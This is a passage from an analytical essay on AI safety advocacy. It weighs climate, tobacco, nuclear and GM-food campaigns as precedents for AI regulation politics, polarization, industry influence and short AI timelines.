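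Evidence from Britain gives this some support. Harrison estimates that Extinction Rebellion, a protest group launched in 2018, raised the probability of certain British climate commitments by 40 to 70 percentage points. A Conservative government wrote the target of net zero emissions into law in June 2019, so mass protest did not immediately turn the target into a left-wing cause. Cross-party agreement lasted about six years, until the Conservative leader promised in October 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law.

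Harrison's estimates are guesses based on two to four hours of research per case. Harrison also looked for cases in which protest might have restrained a technology, so the study cannot show how often protests fail.

American experience gives little reason to think that mass organizing polarizes an issue. The parties split over climate change while the climate movement had few organized supporters, as Skocpol complained. The greater difficulty for AI safety is the lack of a common goal. Screenwriters who strike over AI, residents who oppose a data center and researchers who fear extinction could each get what they want without helping the others.

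### Tobacco as a guide to companies and access

Most people who use tobacco as a precedent start with how companies behave. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) calls AI companies' influence over governments an emergency and looks to other industries for ways to resist it. It uses news coverage of major AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares AI research with tobacco-funded medical research. It cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

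These critics want government action. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, attributes the fall in smoking to regulation rather than voluntary change by the industry. Lawsuits are another possible remedy, as they were for tobacco campaigners in 1998. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims, and that courts have denied chatbots the legal protection that websites have for their users' posts.

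AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* raises a good objection to the tobacco comparison. In December 1953, cigarette executives agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Many AI executives instead warn that their own products could be catastrophic. AI Frontiers also says this limits the comparison, though it adds that the warnings may not be altruistic.

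That objection applies to only part of the industry. Gage describes the investors behind Leading the Future as believing that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China, but Anthropic funds campaigns for stricter rules. The tobacco industry split in a similar way when Philip Morris supported federal regulation, and its competitors called the 2009 law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." Some critics of Anthropic now likewise complain that the rules it supports would protect it from competition.

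A friendly company can help a movement get a hearing, but it can also divide the movement, as the proposed tobacco settlement divided anti-tobacco campaigners in 1997. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally when serious limits are at stake, because any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of catastrophe will also reduce profits. Its author, who managed New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign, now advises Guardrails Alliance. An affiliate of Public First, by contrast, takes Anthropic's money. A federal bill that Anthropic accepted and Guardrails rejected could divide the two groups in the same way.

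Preemption is the best reason to treat tobacco as the precedent for access. Cigarette companies wanted to deal with 50 state legislatures instead of thousands of city councils, and much of the AI industry similarly wants to deal with Congress instead of the states. The White House has proposed that states keep control over zoning, consumer protection and their own use of AI, but lose the power to limit AI development. Such a law would close the route through state legislatures that advocates used to win their laws in California and New York.

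AI safety advocates may be in a stronger position than tobacco campaigners were. State laws that preempted local smoking rules often set weak limits, while a federal law that preempted state AI rules could be stricter than any of them. AI companies would need Democratic votes in Congress to pass such a law, and Democrats can demand stricter rules in exchange for those votes. But if advocates lose that negotiation, the tobacco precedent suggests that states will not soon regain the power to regulate AI.

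### Nuclear power and GM food as warnings about fear

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that exaggerated fears held back nuclear power and led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* blames the antinuclear movement for destroying civilian nuclear power in America and says opposition to genetic engineering slowed useful innovations in farming.

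The argument is strongest for deaths that nobody notices, such as those from coal smoke. If AI speeds up the search for new medicines, delaying AI by several years could also kill people who never learn a treatment was possible.

The historical claim is too simple, since falling demand and rising costs would have stopped many American reactors even without protests. The comparison with nuclear power also assumes that fears of AI are exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. Most of the world would survive even a bad reactor accident and could learn from it, but people who fear losing control of AI think there may be no chance to learn from that mistake.

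Neither Ng nor Reason blames only activists. Ng accuses oil companies of spreading fear about nuclear power, and large AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free competitors. Reason faults developers for offering most people little direct benefit, and cites a Pew poll in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to be good for society over the next two decades. Their warnings are mainly about policy; the antinuclear and anti-GM groups themselves suffered little from their successes.

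AI safety advocates could face a stronger backlash than opponents of nuclear power and GM food did, and face it sooner. Many people use chatbots every day and would notice at once if a new rule took one away, whereas few missed the reactors that were never built. A limit on training future models would be less provocative because people could keep the models they have, but they might still see other countries benefit from newer ones within months. Opponents of Golden Rice had more than a decade before criticism of them became a serious nuisance.

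Ng also complains that organizations test many messages and use whichever one alarms people most. He describes a large British study in which messages about extinction did poorly, while those about warfare, the environment, jobs and harm to children did better. Advocates are entitled to talk about what worries people, but a claim chosen for its popularity may be weak. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that water use by data centers is one subject on which AI safety people and the wider opposition to AI differ. If safety groups adopted the wider opposition's claims about water and these turned out to be exaggerated, critics could use them to discredit everything else the groups say.

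### GM protests as evidence that activists can slow a technology

Harrison's longer study for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, examines whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development. It draws on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. GM food is an encouraging precedent for activists because its opponents beat rich companies without any disaster to point to.

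According to the study, European opinion turned against GM food after events that had little to do with its safety, including an outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Small stunts got wide coverage, and Green parties in several governments helped block approvals. Harrison estimates that the protests raised the probability of the EU's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Protesters also faced few consequences for breaking the law, as courts acquitted many of those who tore up crops and mainstream groups stayed on good terms with them.

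Despite all this, the study concluded that a pause on AI was unlikely in the short run, mainly because protesters had no allies in power. They have some now, though most want to regulate AI rather than pause it. One of the study's reasons for hope has disappeared since 2023. It assumed that AI companies were spending less on politics than biotech companies once had. Biotech companies spent over $140 million on American lobbying from 1998 to 2003, while Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million.

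Several things that helped in Europe are also missing in the United States:

- GM food offered shoppers very little, and supermarkets could replace the ingredients cheaply. Many people and businesses find AI useful and have no good substitute.
- A few European governments could block approvals for the whole EU. No group of American states has that power, and companies can threaten to move to a friendlier state.
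- Governments did not see GM crops as vital to their security, whereas American and Chinese leaders see AI that way.

The GM case is therefore better evidence about what Europe might do. It may also lead protesters to underestimate the risks of disruption. GM campaigners had no allies inside Monsanto to lose, but many AI safety researchers work for the companies that protesters would disrupt. If a blockade offended those researchers, the movement could lose some of its best access to the companies.

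### Names and donors

If "AI" became a stigmatized word like "GMO", publishers and toy makers would advertise their products as free of it. AI companies would lose sales, but safety advocates might gain support. "Cap-and-trade" is a closer precedent for the movement's own vocabulary, and it survived in California long after opponents had attacked it nationally. A label such as "AI safety" is therefore unlikely to become a large and lasting burden.

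The label "effective altruist" is harder to drop than the name of a bill because it describes people, and advocates cannot easily hide their employers or donors. None of the four policy fights left campaigners with a label quite like this, so they are of little help in predicting how long the stigma will last.

The American Legacy Foundation is a better precedent for AI safety's funding than climate donors, few of whom earned their money from the companies they wanted to regulate. The foundation's income fell with the cigarette companies' market share. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, and a fall in their price could likewise shrink donations to AI safety without anyone turning against the cause.

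### Why AI might fit no precedent

Some people think these comparisons are mostly beside the point because regulating AI is already popular with voters of both parties. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when a partisan politician takes up a popular issue, the politician looks better and the issue looks no worse. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many conservatives who dislike him said he was right. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal crackdown in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism.

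People could judge those issues from experience, because they knew what they paid in shops and did not want cameras recording where they drove. By contrast, Merkley and Stecula found that a Democratic endorsement made Republicans more skeptical of climate science, which few people can check for themselves. AI has issues of both kinds. Democrats can probably oppose data centers without alienating Republicans who live near one, but their support for rules on loss of control of AI may be riskier.

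Politicians also may not vote for a policy that their voters support. Most Republicans support background checks on gun buyers, yet only four Republican senators voted for a bill to expand them in 2013, and it failed. AI safety bills could fail the same way even if garrison is right about the public.

Other technologies have been widely unpopular too. Opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999. But public concern can fall quickly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI dropped from 67% to 36% in two years. Recent American polls found more than 60% worried about similar dangers. Because the questions and countries differ, neither result establishes how stable the concern is, but a movement should not count on it lasting.

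The argument from speed is better. GM crops reached Europe in March 1996 and approvals had stopped by the end of 1998, which was quick for politics, but AI models can improve a lot in that time. Coal plants changed little during the cap-and-trade fight, whereas an AI bill may become law after the models it was written for have gone out of use. Each new model or incident also gives people a reason to change their minds, in either direction.

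### When a five-year cost is as bad as a permanent one

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project sharply shortened their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI.

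Forecasts of slower AI progress leave more time. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. At that rate, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society over decades.

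This table uses the half-life formula from earlier to compare a cost that fades with a permanent one of the same initial size, if the decisive period for AI policy lasts one year, two and a half years or 20 years. The 40-year half-life is roughly that of state preemption of smoking rules.

| Half-life of the cost | Damage over 1 year | Over 2.5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 85% of a permanent cost | 67% | 14% |
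| 5 years | 93% | 85% | 34% |
| 40 years | 99% | 98% | 85% |

If only the next year matters, a cost with a half-life of five years does almost as much damage as a permanent one, and even over two and a half years the difference is small. Tobacco control advocates waited 11 years between their failed Senate bill and the federal law of 2009, and climate advocates waited 12 years for theirs. If the White House stops listening to AI safety advocates in 2027, they may not have time to regain its attention.

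Short timelines also reduce the value of a good reputation in the 2030s, so backlash may sometimes be worth accepting. A campaign that won strict rules in 2027 and left its organizers widely disliked by 2035 could be worthwhile for someone who expects superhuman AI within a year or two. Such a person should most want to avoid a cost that begins at once and affects the few people able to act in time. garrison thinks that Trump may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a freeze on the most advanced AI. If so, access to Trump matters more than a good reputation among congressional staff.

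The long run would matter, though, if advocates won the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want as a first step towards an international agreement. The decisive period would become much longer, and advocates would have to defend the pause through several elections, so the enemies they had made in winning it would matter a great deal. Even a first set of rules would start a struggle lasting decades, in themayadecline's view.

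The forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then reported little change in August. At the time, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate now implies. Dates that moved so far in three months could move back, and a movement that had used up its goodwill on one fight in 2027 would then be in serious trouble.

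### How to check the comparisons by the end of 2028

Each comparison leads to different expectations for the next two years:

- **Climate:** The gap between Republican and Democratic voters on stricter AI regulation grows from its current 13 to 24 points to more than 30. Almost no Republicans vote for a federal law on advanced AI, and at least one loses a primary mainly for supporting AI rules.
- **Tobacco:** Lawsuits produce damaging company documents and a large settlement before Congress passes a major law. When it does act, at least one leading AI company supports the bill and ten or more Republican senators vote for it. If Congress preempts state AI laws, the states still have not recovered their power by the end of 2028.
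- **Nuclear power:** A serious accident turns people sharply against AI, and about half of the change disappears within a year, as it did after Three Mile Island. Companies cancel many data centers because of financing and power costs, and commentators blame protesters.
- **GM food:** An event with little connection to catastrophic risk sets off a wave of opposition. Large businesses begin to advertise products as free of AI, and Europe restricts new models that the United States allows, but American voters do not divide by party.

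If Garrison is right, Republican voters' support for regulation will stay at about its current level even as Democrats campaign on it, and more Republican legislators will come to agree with those voters. A party-line vote in Congress would not refute this, because loyalty to Trump could also produce one. It would be stronger evidence against Garrison if the same pollster asked Republican voters the same question in 2026 and 2028 and found that their support had collapsed.
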